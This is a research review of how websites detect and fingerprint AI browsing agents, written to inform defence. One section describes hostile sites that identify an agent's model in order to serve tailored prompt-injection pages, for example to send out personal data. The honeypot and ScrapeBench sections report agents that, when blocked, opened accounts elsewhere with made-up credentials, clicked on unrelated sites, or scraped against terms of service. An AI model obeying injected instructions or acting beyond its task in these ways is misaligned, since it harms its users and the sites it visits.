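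Cloudflare stopped some requests that used the names ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User. The ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User requests came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, while Claude for Chrome and Comet kept working in browsers on the researchers' computers. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

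FP-Agent had a large advantage in this comparison because it had trained on thousands of labelled visits by the same seven agents to the same pages, and it classified recordings without having to stop anyone. The comparison also leaves out how many people each system would wrongly flag.

The free controls also had a narrower purpose. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* describes the switch as targeting crawlers that collect training data and bots that behave like them. The free plan also includes Bot Fight Mode, which according to Cloudflare detects simple bots from cloud hosts and headless browsers (those that run without a visible window). Wang and colleagues do not report whether they had turned it on. Atlas, Comet and Claude for Chrome would probably have passed it anyway, since they ran in ordinary browser windows on local computers.

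The test is good evidence that a site cannot stop browsing agents with tools designed for crawlers. It provides no evidence about Cloudflare's paid product for large companies, which the researchers did not try. According to Cloudflare's *Enterprise Bot Management*, that product detects sophisticated bots and unusual activity on a customer's particular site.

Cloudflare has also changed its free controls since the test. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced separate settings for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents on every plan, including the free one. The agent setting explicitly covers a model such as Claude or Gemini controlling Chrome. Cloudflare planned to retire the old switch in September, and in November it added controls for individual personal agents. It has also introduced Precursor, which follows pointer and keyboard activity through a whole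 session (Elmore and Wolters, *Introducing Precursor*).

A repeat of the test could therefore turn out differently, but a setting that blocks agents works only on those Cloudflare recognises. A newer Cloudflare tool that shows site owners which AI assistants are logging in or signing up has the same limit. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, requests from assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise "appear as ordinary traffic".

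### Visitors the experiment left out

FP-Agent's results come from a closed-set test, in which every visitor belonged to a class the detector had trained on. Meta's Muse, which sent most of the agent requests in the security firm data Southern reported, was not among the seven agents. FP-Agent would have to label a visit from Muse as one of the other agents or as a person. Wang and colleagues say they did not design the detector to identify new agents, but a site could add one by recording its visits and retraining. They expect some of the differences between agents and people to carry over to new products. They did not test this by leaving an agent out of the training data, though they had done so with tasks. They have published their code and recordings, so others could run that test.

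The experiment also had no ordinary scripted bots, which follow fixed steps, and FP-Agent has no label for them. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent? (2026)* treats people, bots and agents as three separate classes, because older detectors assumed that every visitor was either a person or a bot. A scripted bot may use Playwright, a browser-control tool that Skyvern also uses, and leave similar traces. A site could then mistake a simple price-scraping script for a customer's agent.

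The human visitors were all undergraduates at one university. Many shoppers use websites in ways that look more automated. A password manager fills in a form without pressing any keys, a phone user has no mouse pointer to move, and someone using a screen reader may jump from one button to the next. The experiment did not measure how often FP-Agent would flag such people, and roughly 110 human test sessions are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms on a busy site. The researchers also do not report whether any student's sessions appeared in both the training and test data. If so, training on that student's computer and typing habits may have helped the classifier on the test.

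Either a person or an agent controlled each recorded session from start to finish. But Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (August 2026) that behaviour on sites using Precursor often shifts from human to agent and back within a session.

The agents also made little effort to hide. Skyvern misreported some details, giving New York time and a larger screen on a Mac set to Los Angeles time, but none of the seven closely imitated human typing or pointer movement. Developers could make them do so. Anyone running Browser Use can edit the delays between its key presses, which are set in its public code, and other researchers have tested detectors against agents that imitate people. A routine update can also make a fingerprint out of date. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed while Wang and colleagues were still collecting their data, so a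 site using such a detector would have to keep recording new versions of each agent and retraining the detector on them.

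## Whether the traces come from the model or from the software driving the browser

Each of the seven agents in the FP-Agent experiment combined a language model with its own harness, so the results could not show which had produced the traces. However, Wang and colleagues found some of the typing habits in the published code of Skyvern and Browser Use, which suggests that those habits came from the harness. A detector that recognises the harness may keep working when a developer switches to a new model. If a hostile website could recognise the model, that could help it choose its attack.

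Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary et al., 2026) concluded that its detector recognised automation software and did not need the pauses in which a model works out its next step. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro et al., 2026) used those pauses, along with other traces, to identify which model was driving an agent.

### Detectors without a label for agents

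Choudhary and colleagues compared humans, bots and AI agents. The human sessions came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Reliably labelled recordings of real bots are hard to get, so the researchers simulated 5,000 bots by drawing values such as click length and typing speed from assumed ranges. For the agents, they recorded 1,025 sessions of Claude controlling Chrome through Playwright on ten tasks, such as logging in, filling in a form and reading Wikipedia.

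They first trained four detectors on human and bot sessions only, then ran them on the agent sessions.

| Type of detector | Agents it labelled as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 39.1% |
| Transformer for tables of data (SAINT) | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost | 0% |

A detector with only two labels must classify every visitor as a person or a bot. It learns a boundary between the people and the bots in its training data, and an unfamiliar kind of visitor can fall on either side. The two neural networks gave the agents an average 63% probability of being bots, not far above the 50% needed for a bot label, and labeled many of them human.

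XGBoost detected every agent because it relied on the absence of scroll and pointer events. The researchers call this a coincidence and expect such detection to be brittle. That seems harsh, since the detectors they recommend also depend largely on missing events.

They then added agent sessions to the training data under a third label and trained three types of classifier on ten random splits. In all 30 runs, the classifiers recognised every agent in the test and labelled nothing else as an agent.

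The researchers attribute the earlier errors to the missing label, but the training data also changed. The new detectors were trained on hundreds of sessions by the same model, using the same software, on the same tasks. A two-label detector could probably also have caught these agents if its training data had included them, labeled as bots, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

The third label matters more for how a site responds. A shop that labels visitors only as bots or people will either treat a customer's shopping agent like a program that tests stolen passwords or fail to notice it. With a separate label for agents, the shop can ask the agent's user to confirm a purchase and still block the password tester. But like FP-Agent, the detector has to give an unfamiliar kind of visitor one of its existing labels.

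### Perfect recall from a useless detector

Choudhary and colleagues tested all 9,401 combinations of one to five features, chosen from 17 measures of behaviour, to find out how little data a site needs to collect. The straightness of the pointer's path was the only feature that caught every agent on its own, but the detector using it did so by labelling every visitor an agent.

The detector labelled every test session as an agent. Its recall for agents was therefore 1, and a company could truthfully advertise it as catching every agent. Agents made up a third of the sessions, so a third of the flags were correct, which gave a precision of 0.33 and an F1 score of 0.5 for agents. The F1 scores for people and for bots were zero, so the average over the three classes was 0.17.

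### Signs of the automation software

The researchers had expected to recognise agents by their rhythm of long pauses and bursts of action. Four of the 17 features measured this rhythm, including the time before the first action and the share of gaps longer than a second.

They then removed the features one at a time, at each step dropping the one that contributed least to the overall score, provided the detector still caught every agent. All four rhythm features were gone by the tenth step. After 15 steps, two features remained: how often the browser reported pointer movement, and how much the length of a click varied. Playwright generates few pointer movements, and its clicks all last about the same time. These are properties of Playwright, so using a different model to give the instructions should not change them.

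With only these two features, the average F1 score over the three classes fell from 0.99 to 0.90, because the detector confused more people with bots. It still caught every agent and wrongly flagged nobody as one. According to the paper, every detector in the search also had seven yes-or-no signals, such as whether the visitor had scrolled at all, so a site would need slightly more than the two features.

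The experiment shows that the pauses were unnecessary for this task, but they may still hold information. Because it used only one model and one automation tool, the experiment couldn't directly test whether another model would leave the same traces.

A bigger weakness is that this study simulated its bots. Like the FP-Agent experiment, it included no recordings of real scripts that use Playwright to follow fixed steps. Such scripts should leave the same signs as an agent, though the pauses might help to tell the two apart, because a fixed script doesn't wait for a model.

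### Agents that imitate people

Choudhary and colleagues also tested 1,274 sessions in which the agent imitated human behaviour at four increasing levels of realism. Recall stayed at 100% at every level for all three types of classifier. Traces from the automation software can therefore survive considerable efforts to look human, at least for the one type of automation the study covered.

The paper reports 22,990 predictions without a missed agent, but the evidence is weaker than this total suggests. Each session appears in it ten times, once for each random split of the data. The total also includes the 1,025 sessions without imitation, most of which the classifiers had seen in training.

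The human data raises more serious doubts. The people in the dataset only solved CAPTCHAs and never typed, scrolled or moved between pages, so a classifier could have learned to treat anyone who types as an agent. The researchers checked for this by removing the features tied to those actions, and the classifiers still made no mistakes about agents.

But pointer movement also depends on the task. Solving a puzzle with a mouse takes almost constant movement, while someone reading a long product description may leave the mouse alone for a minute. The study therefore gives little idea of how many ordinary shoppers the detector would flag. Choudhary and colleagues recommend also testing people and agents on the same tasks, as in the FP-Agent experiment. Two of the paper's six authors work for a company, Kontext, which may have a commercial interest in agent detection.

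### Fourteen models in one harness

Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that a website had already identified its visitor as an agent, and tried to work out which model the agent was using. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several that anyone can download. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, either finding answers on Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives the model only screenshots.

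A script recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, as a website's own script could. It did not record pointer movement. The researchers calculated 41 features from each session and trained several types of classifier, of which XGBoost did best overall.

The paper's headline F1 score of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, and the lowest score was 45%, for a small downloadable model on a shopping task. Random guessing would score about 7%.

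The most informative features measured pauses: how much the gaps between events varied, how long the agent waited between clicks and how long it took to begin. Such timing might depend more on the computers that run a model than on the model itself. To check this, the researchers ran three downloadable models on two serving programs, which load a model and return its output. A classifier trained on sessions from one program and tested on the other scored 83% to 84%. Without timing features, using only features such as where the agent clicked and how far it scrolled, it scored 70% to 73%, roughly double the score for guessing. The researchers did not vary the type of chip or the location of the servers, so a commercial model's pace may still depend partly on its provider's equipment.

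Differences in ability alone do not explain how the classifier told the models apart. UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating screens, answered only 3% of one set of Wikipedia questions correctly, but the classifier identified it with an F1 score of 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and was harder to identify, with an F1 score of 69%.

### The same models in another harness

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Browser Use, a harness that gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. They used two sets of tasks and six of the models, so guessing among the six would give an F1 score of about 0.17.

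| Harness in training | F1 on Midscene.js sessions | F1 on Browser Use sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

A classifier trained to recognise a model in one harness did no better than guessing when the same model used the other. Training on data from both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, but only because the classifier had then seen every model in both. The researchers did not test this classifier on a third harness.

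Classifiers also did poorly on websites they had not been trained on. When they were trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the other way round, their F1 scores averaged 0.26 to 0.30 across the 14 models. Even on the same website, testing them on a different set of tasks reduced the score to between 0.41 and 0.56. Training on both sets of tasks brought it back to between 0.71 and 0.81. A large website could collect data on varied tasks from its own pages, but it could not assume that a classifier bought from another site would work.

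### New models and added delays

Models that the classifier has never seen will also visit a real website. For this open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier could tell that model's sessions from those of the 13 known models. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random session by the unknown model as less familiar than a random session by a known one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

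Scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, and most were above 0.6. Seed-2.0-Lite, the model behind the headline figure, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier recognised its sessions easily once it had examples of them, but without examples they looked like other models' sessions. A site that relied on this method would often mistake a newly released model for an older one.

The site could then add the new model by recording its sessions and retraining the classifier. Fitting the classifier takes about three seconds, and fewer than a third of the training sessions were enough to come close to the best score. Collecting the original sessions took about three days, and access to the commercial models cost $2,890.

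The researchers also tried to hide the models' pace by adding random delays between actions. The existing classifier became much less accurate as the delays grew. After retraining on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links.

Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure had a similar effect. In a test with four models, it cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining the classifier raised the score to 0.96. Both defences can delay a site that doesn't know about them, but they fail against one that can run the same agent with the same settings and record the results.

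### How the two results fit together

When an agent acts on a web page, the model largely determines what the agent clicks, types or opens, and how long it takes to choose. The automation software determines which events the browser then reports, including whether the pointer travels to the button and how long the click lasts.

Choudhary and colleagues could recognise agents just from how they moved and clicked. Playwright, the software driving the browser, does both so differently from people that including the pauses did not improve recognition. In the main experiment by Lugoloobi and colleagues, all 14 models acted through the same software, so the classifier could tell them apart only by their choices and pace.

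The harness also influences those choices. It controls what the model sees, which actions it can take and how often it makes a decision. This explains why a classifier trained in one harness failed in the other.

Kang and colleagues ran the opposite comparison, using one model, GPT-5.4-mini, in three harnesses (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern). Their classifier distinguished the three without error from behaviour alone. Since the model was the same, the differences most likely came from the harness. AutoGen left the longest gaps between events, probably because it calls the model before each action. The researchers ran each agent only 30 times and did not test later versions.

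A shop can therefore use behaviour to recognise automation and, with suitable training data, a familiar harness. It can identify the model much less reliably. If a regulator wanted websites to block one model, perhaps because of a known safety fault, behavioural detection would miss many of that model's visits and block other models by mistake. The agent's developer knows which model the agent is running and could enforce the rule more accurately.

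The distinction also suggests that users could hide which model they use without hiding that they use an agent. Random delays disguise the model's pace but should not remove signs of the automation software.

### What a hostile site could do with the answer

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in the text of a web page that an agent will read. The agent may follow these instead of the user's instructions, for example by sending personal data to the attacker. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) described how a site could recognise an agent and show it a different page with hidden instructions. A site that also knew which model the agent used could choose instructions that had already worked on that model.

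Models differ widely in how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a downloadable model, but on none of the closed models in the competition. An attacker who could not tell these models apart would waste many attempts.

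A site that can identify the model can also make an attack harder to discover by showing the harmful page only to the model it targets and the normal page to everyone else. A security researcher who inspects the site with a different model would then find nothing wrong.

However, some attacks work without this knowledge. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that succeeded against several model families in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Their success rates are probably higher than a real website's would be, because participants could see the agent's conversation with the user before writing an attack. Only eight of the scenarios involved an agent operating a screen.

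Lugoloobi and colleagues describe two other uses for the information. A site could give an expensive model confusing or repetitive pages that make it reason for longer, which would raise the user's bill. It could also show misleading content only to a particular model, perhaps to steer a purchase. The researchers did not carry out either attack. Their experiment supports the claim that a site can identify the model, and the attacks are a plausible extension of that.

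Websites seldom seem to show agents different content. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites, once identifying as an ordinary browser and once as ChatGPT-User, keeping everything else the same. As ChatGPT-User, they received the same page on 74% of sites, a refusal on 21% and an altered page on 5%. Content written only for agents was rare. In other comparisons, they varied the client software and the network, but not the visitor's behaviour on the page, so their method would not detect a site that inferred the model from its behaviour. Users are also unlikely to notice such a site, because they usually see the agent's answer and not the page.

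A hostile site can tolerate far more errors than a shop, because a shop that misidentifies a visitor may lose a sale, while an attacker who guesses the wrong model wastes only one attempt. The attacker's main difficulty is getting enough data. In the 14-model experiment, the average F1 score was 0.12 after five recorded events, 0.27 after ten and 0.72 after about 100. An agent that opens one page, reads it and leaves would reveal little about its model unless it announced its name.

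## What server logs and connection data reveal: two honeypot studies

An agent that opens one page and leaves produces little behaviour to analyse, but the server still receives its address, handshake, headers and request times. Two groups of researchers sent agents to honeypot sites to measure how much this data reveals. Fayolle and colleagues, writing in June 2026, also tested common defences. Kang and colleagues, whose paper was published the same month and revised in November, also measured how quickly the evidence builds up. Both groups identified nearly every visitor from a full record, but did much worse with only the data available at the start of a visit.

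### Ten copies of one website

Fayolle and colleagues built ten nearly identical sites, each with a clock, some text and a short form. One had no defences, seven had a single type of defence, and two combined several. To pass, a visitor had to submit the form with a code that the page generated new for each visit.

In January and February 2026, the researchers sent 12 tools to these sites. Three were download tools (cURL, wget and Scrapy), three were scripted browsing tools (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer), and six were agents. Of the agents, Claude for Chrome, the open-source agent OpenClaw and the content extractor Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' computers. ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran in the cloud, and Browser Use ran in both places. The researchers also made 40 visits by hand. In total, 1,383 visits were usable.

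Neither robots.txt nor a filter on User-Agent names stopped any of the agents. Scrapy was the only tool that stayed away, because it obeys robots.txt by default. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents respect websites' rules on scraping. GPT fetched robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but complied in only 14% of cases. When agents gave a reason for scraping a site that prohibited it, they usually cited permission in robots.txt and ignored the terms of service.

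The proof-of-work system, Anubis, stopped the three download tools but none of the agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes proof-of-work as a way to make large-scale abuse require more computation, but an agent that fills in a single form has little to compute.

A CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo was the most effective single defence and stopped most of the agents. Browser Use sometimes found the right spot on the screen but failed to click it. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing safety rules against getting round human checks, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks. The CAPTCHA might do worse against an agent whose developer hasn't set such rules.

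Two agents, both running in ordinary Chrome on the researchers' computers, passed every defence, including both combinations. Combining the CAPTCHA with other defences stopped no more agents than the CAPTCHA alone. Most of the agents used models released in 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably pass more often. Bot operators can also pay commercial services to solve challenges. According to *Broken Gates* (2026), these services nearly always succeed against explicit challenges but do much worse against reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background.

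Some agents left for other websites when a site blocked them. Skyvern sometimes went to the CAPTCHA company's website and tried to open an account with made-up credentials. ChatGPT Agent sometimes moved to the other honeypot sites and clicked buttons there. A shop that blocks an agent has no record of what the agent then does elsewhere, though the agent's developer may have one.

### Stealth settings

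Browser Use and Crawl4AI offer stealth modes that are supposed to hide automation, but these modes often made the agents easier to detect. Both passed reCAPTCHA v3 in their ordinary modes and failed it in stealth mode.

A stealth setting typically changes some of the browser's properties but not others, which can produce combinations that no real browser has. Crawl4AI's stealth mode even reported a permission state that isn't part of the web standard. Browser Use's stealth mode had a simpler problem, because nearly all its visits came from datacentre addresses with a record of abuse. The researchers could not tell whether its developer had intended this.

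In one case, though, an agent's stealth mode passed a defence that had stopped its ordinary mode. Developers can also fix an inconsistency once they learn of it, so a site should not count on stealth modes remaining this easy to detect.

### What the address reveals

Fayolle and colleagues looked up every visitor's address in a commercial reputation service.

| Visitor | Networks used | Addresses listed as hosting | Addresses listed as abusive |
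|---|---|---|---|
| People and local agents | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Skyvern | 34 | 1% | 0% |
| Browser Use, cloud | 35 | 2% | 2% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% | 14% |
| Browser Use, cloud, stealth mode | 3 | 98% | 98% |

An agent on the user's computer has the user's IP address, so the lookup cannot tell the agent from the user. It also almost never flagged Skyvern or the ordinary cloud version of Browser Use, which used home internet connections. A site that blocked datacentre addresses would have stopped most visits by ChatGPT Agent, which openly identifies itself in its headers, but let the less open agents through.

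### What the handshake reveals

A JA4 code summarises the opening of an encrypted connection. Its first part is readable and gives the type of connection, the encryption version, and the number of encryption methods and extensions the program offers. The other two parts are hashes of the lists of methods and extensions. Chrome offered 15 encryption methods over a standard connection, while wget offered 75. *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (Jarad and Bicakci, 2026) reports that many simple scrapers stand out in this way.

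ChatGPT Agent offered 28 methods and 12 extensions in every connection, and no other tool in the experiment had the same code.

The connection codes did not distinguish agents that used the researchers' own Chrome from a person using it. That browser produced three codes, depending on whether it connected over QUIC or the older TCP and whether it was resuming an earlier connection. All three appeared when a person was browsing, when Claude for Chrome was in control and when Browser Use ran locally.

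### Scoring a telling detail

Fayolle and colleagues devised a score for how strongly a particular value points to a particular tool. They multiply the share of the tool's visits that have the value by the share of all other visits that do not:

score = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels on every visit, and no other visitor did, so its score is 1 × 1 = 1, the maximum. Claude for Chrome's most common handshake appeared in 60% of its connections and about 12% of everyone else's, so its score is 0.60 × 0.88, or about 0.53.

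According to the counts in the paper's appendix, Claude for Chrome made only 75 of the 226 connections with this handshake, so a rule that treated it as Claude's signature would have been wrong two times out of three. The rule would do far worse on a real site, where most visitors with Chrome's handshake are people using Chrome. The second score therefore does not mean that a visitor with this handshake has a 53% chance of being Claude. The score can be fairly high because it compares Claude with all the other visitors pooled together, most of whom never produced that handshake.

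### Combining the layers

The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each visit as human or as coming from a particular tool. They left out the three download tools, which cannot supply browser properties.

| Data available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handshake | 45.4% |
| Address | 59.6% |
| Address and handshake | 80.6% |
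| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Together, the address and handshake identified the cloud agents without error, and the remaining errors were among tools running on the researchers' own computers. A page script collects most of the browser properties, so the 99.3% figure applies to a site that inspects the visitor's browser, not to one that only keeps server logs.

Even the lower figures may be too high for ordinary websites. The classifier's inputs included the address, so it could have learned which tools the researchers ran from which of their four locations. The most common screen size also differed, at 2560 × 1440 for the human visits and 1920 × 1080 for Claude for Chrome. That probably reflects the researchers' monitors, but a customer and an agent in the customer's browser would share one screen. About half of the human visits came from Firefox, which Claude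 for Chrome doesn't use. The study offers little evidence that a site could distinguish a local agent from its owner without watching how the visitor types and moves the pointer.

### Six agents, 30 people and three crawlers

Kang and colleagues sent six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) through a site with seven test pages, 30 times each. Thirty people completed the same pages, and three traditional crawlers each visited 30 times. The researchers trained a classifier on 29 visits of each kind and tested whether it could identify the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every visit.

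The results changed considerably between the two versions of the paper.

| Data available to the classifier | Accuracy, June | Accuracy, November |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake and connection settings | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Headers | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Request timing | 100% | 85.7% |
| Behaviour on the page | 87.6% | 100% |
| All combined | 97.1% | 100% |

The perfect June score for timing was suspicious because the researchers had calculated one measure, the variability of the request rate, from all of an agent's visits together. Every visit by that agent would then have had the same value, which would have identified the visit as that agent's. A real site could not calculate this measure because it doesn't know in advance which visits belong to the same agent. The November version drops a timing feature that could have inflated the June score.

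The combined score of 100% covers the agents and people but not the crawlers, which ran no scripts and so left no behavioural data. Behavioural data alone also scored 100% in November, so the combined score does not show that server data added anything to a full recording of the visit.

The June results for headers and handshakes included the three crawlers, which raised the average scores because the classifier identified them perfectly from either kind of data. For the six agents and the people, the average F1 score was only about 0.71 from headers and 0.61 from handshakes.

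Much of the classifier's confusion was between Claude and Gemini, whose connections were nearly identical. In June its F1 score for Gemini was 0.11 using headers and zero using handshakes. Kang and colleagues suggest that the two agents share a back-end system. A simpler explanation is that the researchers used versions of Claude and Gemini that developers connect to their own browser. The shared fingerprint probably came from that browser, in which case it isn't evidence about Anthropic's or Google's systems.

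Both also named "HeadlessChrome", a version of Chrome without a visible window, in their headers, so a site could have flagged them from one line of its log. Browser Use was identifiable because its headers were contradictory. For example, they described a request as being for an image embedded in a page when no page had requested it. Such mistakes make header checks useful, but there is no reason to expect them from an agent in a customer's normal browser.

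### What request timing adds

Timing is attractive for a small website because ordinary server logs already contain it, so the site needs no script and no data about the visitor's device. In the November results, timing identified complete visits better than either headers or handshakes did.

In the June data, Claude and Gemini moved quickly between requests, while AutoGen and Skyvern paused longer, more like a person. Claude was also the most consistent from visit to visit.

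These habits may not carry over to other sites, because every agent received the same instructions and visited the same short pages in the same order. An agent comparing flights would pause differently from one clicking a newsletter button, and a slow connection or a new model could also change the timing. Kang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and the study did not test timing on an unfamiliar task.

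### An early verdict or an accurate one

Kang and colleagues also tested the classifier on only the first few requests of each visit. After three requests, it reached an average F1 score of just over 0.6 on the combined data, mostly because of headers and handshakes. Timing alone scored close to zero this early, because three requests have only two gaps between them.

Loading a single page can take more than three requests, since images and scripts count too, so a site could have this rough classification before the visitor clicks on anything. An average of 0.6 is too low to justify blocking customers, though some of the errors are only one agent mistaken for another. It might be enough to justify logging in more detail or limiting the request rate.

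How long a site can wait before classifying a visitor depends on what it wants to prevent. A shop worried about unauthorised purchases can collect evidence until checkout, but an agent can copy a publisher's article as soon as the first page loads. Kang and colleagues suggest showing visitors a page with nothing sensitive on it before the protected content, to give the classifier time. The extra page would also slow down human readers, and many agents go straight to the page they need.

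### Too few people and computers

Kang and colleagues had all 30 participants use the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers, to protect privacy by keeping the participants' own addresses out of the logs. This left the study with only one example of a human visitor's computer, so the classifier could have learned to recognise that laptop's headers and handshake instead of anything about people.

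Fayolle and colleagues had 40 human visits from two Linux machines, and each test used a fifth of the data, or about eight human visits. Neither study can therefore establish a low false positive rate. Even if Kang and colleagues had tested 30 people on 30 different computers and flagged none, the true false positive rate could still have been almost 10% at 95% confidence.

The small range of computers also makes fingerprints easy to misread. OpenAI's agent probably didn't use Firefox at all, but in June Kang and colleagues concluded that it did in 39% of its sessions, because its handshake code contained the number 28. That number is how many encryption methods the browser offered, and Fayolle and colleagues found that real Firefox offered 17 over a comparable connection. They also found that the code in every connection by ChatGPT Agent began the same way as the one Kang and colleagues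 saw, and that the agent named Chrome in its headers.

Kang and colleagues also treated a handshake with 17 extensions as unique to Skyvern. The code list published by Fayolle and colleagues shows that it is Chrome's standard handshake plus one extension, which a browser adds when it resumes an earlier connection. A returning customer using Chrome could well produce the same code and be turned away by a site that blocked it as a sign of Skyvern.

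### How quickly fingerprints go out of date

Routine updates change many of these traces. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the handshakes of Firefox 136 and Firefox 147 differed by one extension, enough to produce a new code. Chrome replaced an experimental encryption method with its final version in November 2024, and some agents in the June data from Kang and colleagues still used a mixture of the two. Recent versions of Chrome have also largely stopped sending the priority signals that helped identify Skyvern.

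Several of the agents changed noticeably during the four months that Fayolle and colleagues studied them. But neither research team trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later version, so the studies do not show how quickly accuracy falls or how often a site would need to retrain its classifier.

There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. Fayolle and colleagues ran their classifier on four months of uninvited traffic to their sites and found no clear match with any of the agents. They had expected this because nobody had advertised the sites and most of the visitors were crawlers and security scanners. Some fingerprints do appear to carry over between websites. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores both in this study and in the FP-Agent experiment, which a different group ran on a different site.

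## How rare agents are, and what that does to false alarms

Researchers who test a detector in the laboratory choose what share of visits come from agents. In the FP-Agent test, that share was about 93%. On real websites it is well under 1%, so most of the visits that even a very accurate detector flags can be human.

### Counting agents on real websites

The best-documented count comes from Telltale Bot, a detection service sold by Packer's company, Quantable. In the 30 days to 28 November 2026, it observed 9.8 million visitors and classed 0.2% as agents and 44% as bots. Packer counts a visitor as an agent only if it is an AI assistant that uses a real browser and can act for a person, such as Muse or Dots. Excluding bots, about 1 in 300 visitors was an agent. The service has a few dozen customers, many of whom probably signed up because they had trouble with bots, so 44% may be high for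 the web as a whole. Although Packer has a commercial interest in the service, reporting a low share of agents does little to promote it.

Microsoft's figures are lower still. Microsoft Clarity's *What AI Agents Did on Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026* (2026) covers 979 shopping sites, which Microsoft picked because they had the most agent traffic. On 28 November, the busiest day, these sites received 497,870 agent sessions and about 546.4 million human ones, so agents made up 0.09%. Microsoft offers Clarity as a free analytics service and has its dashboard of agent activity to promote. The count also includes Microsoft's own agent, Copilot. Rijo (2026), in *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*, notes that an earlier Clarity study did not explain how the service recognises agents. If it relies on agents identifying themselves, it counts those that pose as ordinary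 browsers as human.

DataDome, which sells bot protection, gives a very different impression. It counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Most of this traffic did not come from browsing agents. Two Meta crawlers made 12.4 billion of the requests, or about half. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) describes one as collecting training data and the other as indexing pages for search. Agents that use a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, which is about 0.7% of the month's total if September had a third of the quarter's requests. In 2025 data from HUMAN, another detection firm, browser-style agents produced only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

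The unit of counting matters as much as the definition of an agent. A crawler that downloads 10,000 product pages makes at least 10,000 requests, but if it runs no scripts, Packer doesn't count it as a visitor. An agent that orders a pair of shoes may make hundreds of requests and still counts as one visitor. DataDome's total is useful for planning server capacity but is little help in estimating how likely the next shopper is to be an agent, because DataDome gives no matching total for everyone else. The company does give a share for one customer, where AI agents by its broad definition made up an average of 9.75% of traffic over 30 days.

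### Bots that pose as AI tools

A count based on names also includes impostors. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's training crawler, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%, so by DataDome's count more than 97% of the requests under each name were genuine. The large totals partly reflect how many requests these tools make.

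DataDome also tested about 700,000 of the most visited websites by sending them requests under false AI names. Most returned the page as normal. The company presents this as a failure to check identity, but a site that is open to everybody would respond the same way.

An average rate can hide a severe problem at one site. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit was a failed sign-in attempt by attackers testing stolen passwords. Cequence, the security company that reported the case, counted about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries that week. A combined count based on the names visitors gave would therefore have been about 60% fake.

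Financial firms report similar trouble. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a survey of 300 leaders of US financial firms by Fingerprint, which sells device identification. 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers, but 40% said their main fear was losing customers by blocking real assistants. Unless an agent signs its requests to prove its identity, the site has to rely on a detector.

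### From error rates to precision

A detector's precision depends on its recall r, its false positive rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all visitors who are agents. Out of N visitors, bN are agents, and the detector correctly flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are people or bots, and it wrongly flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

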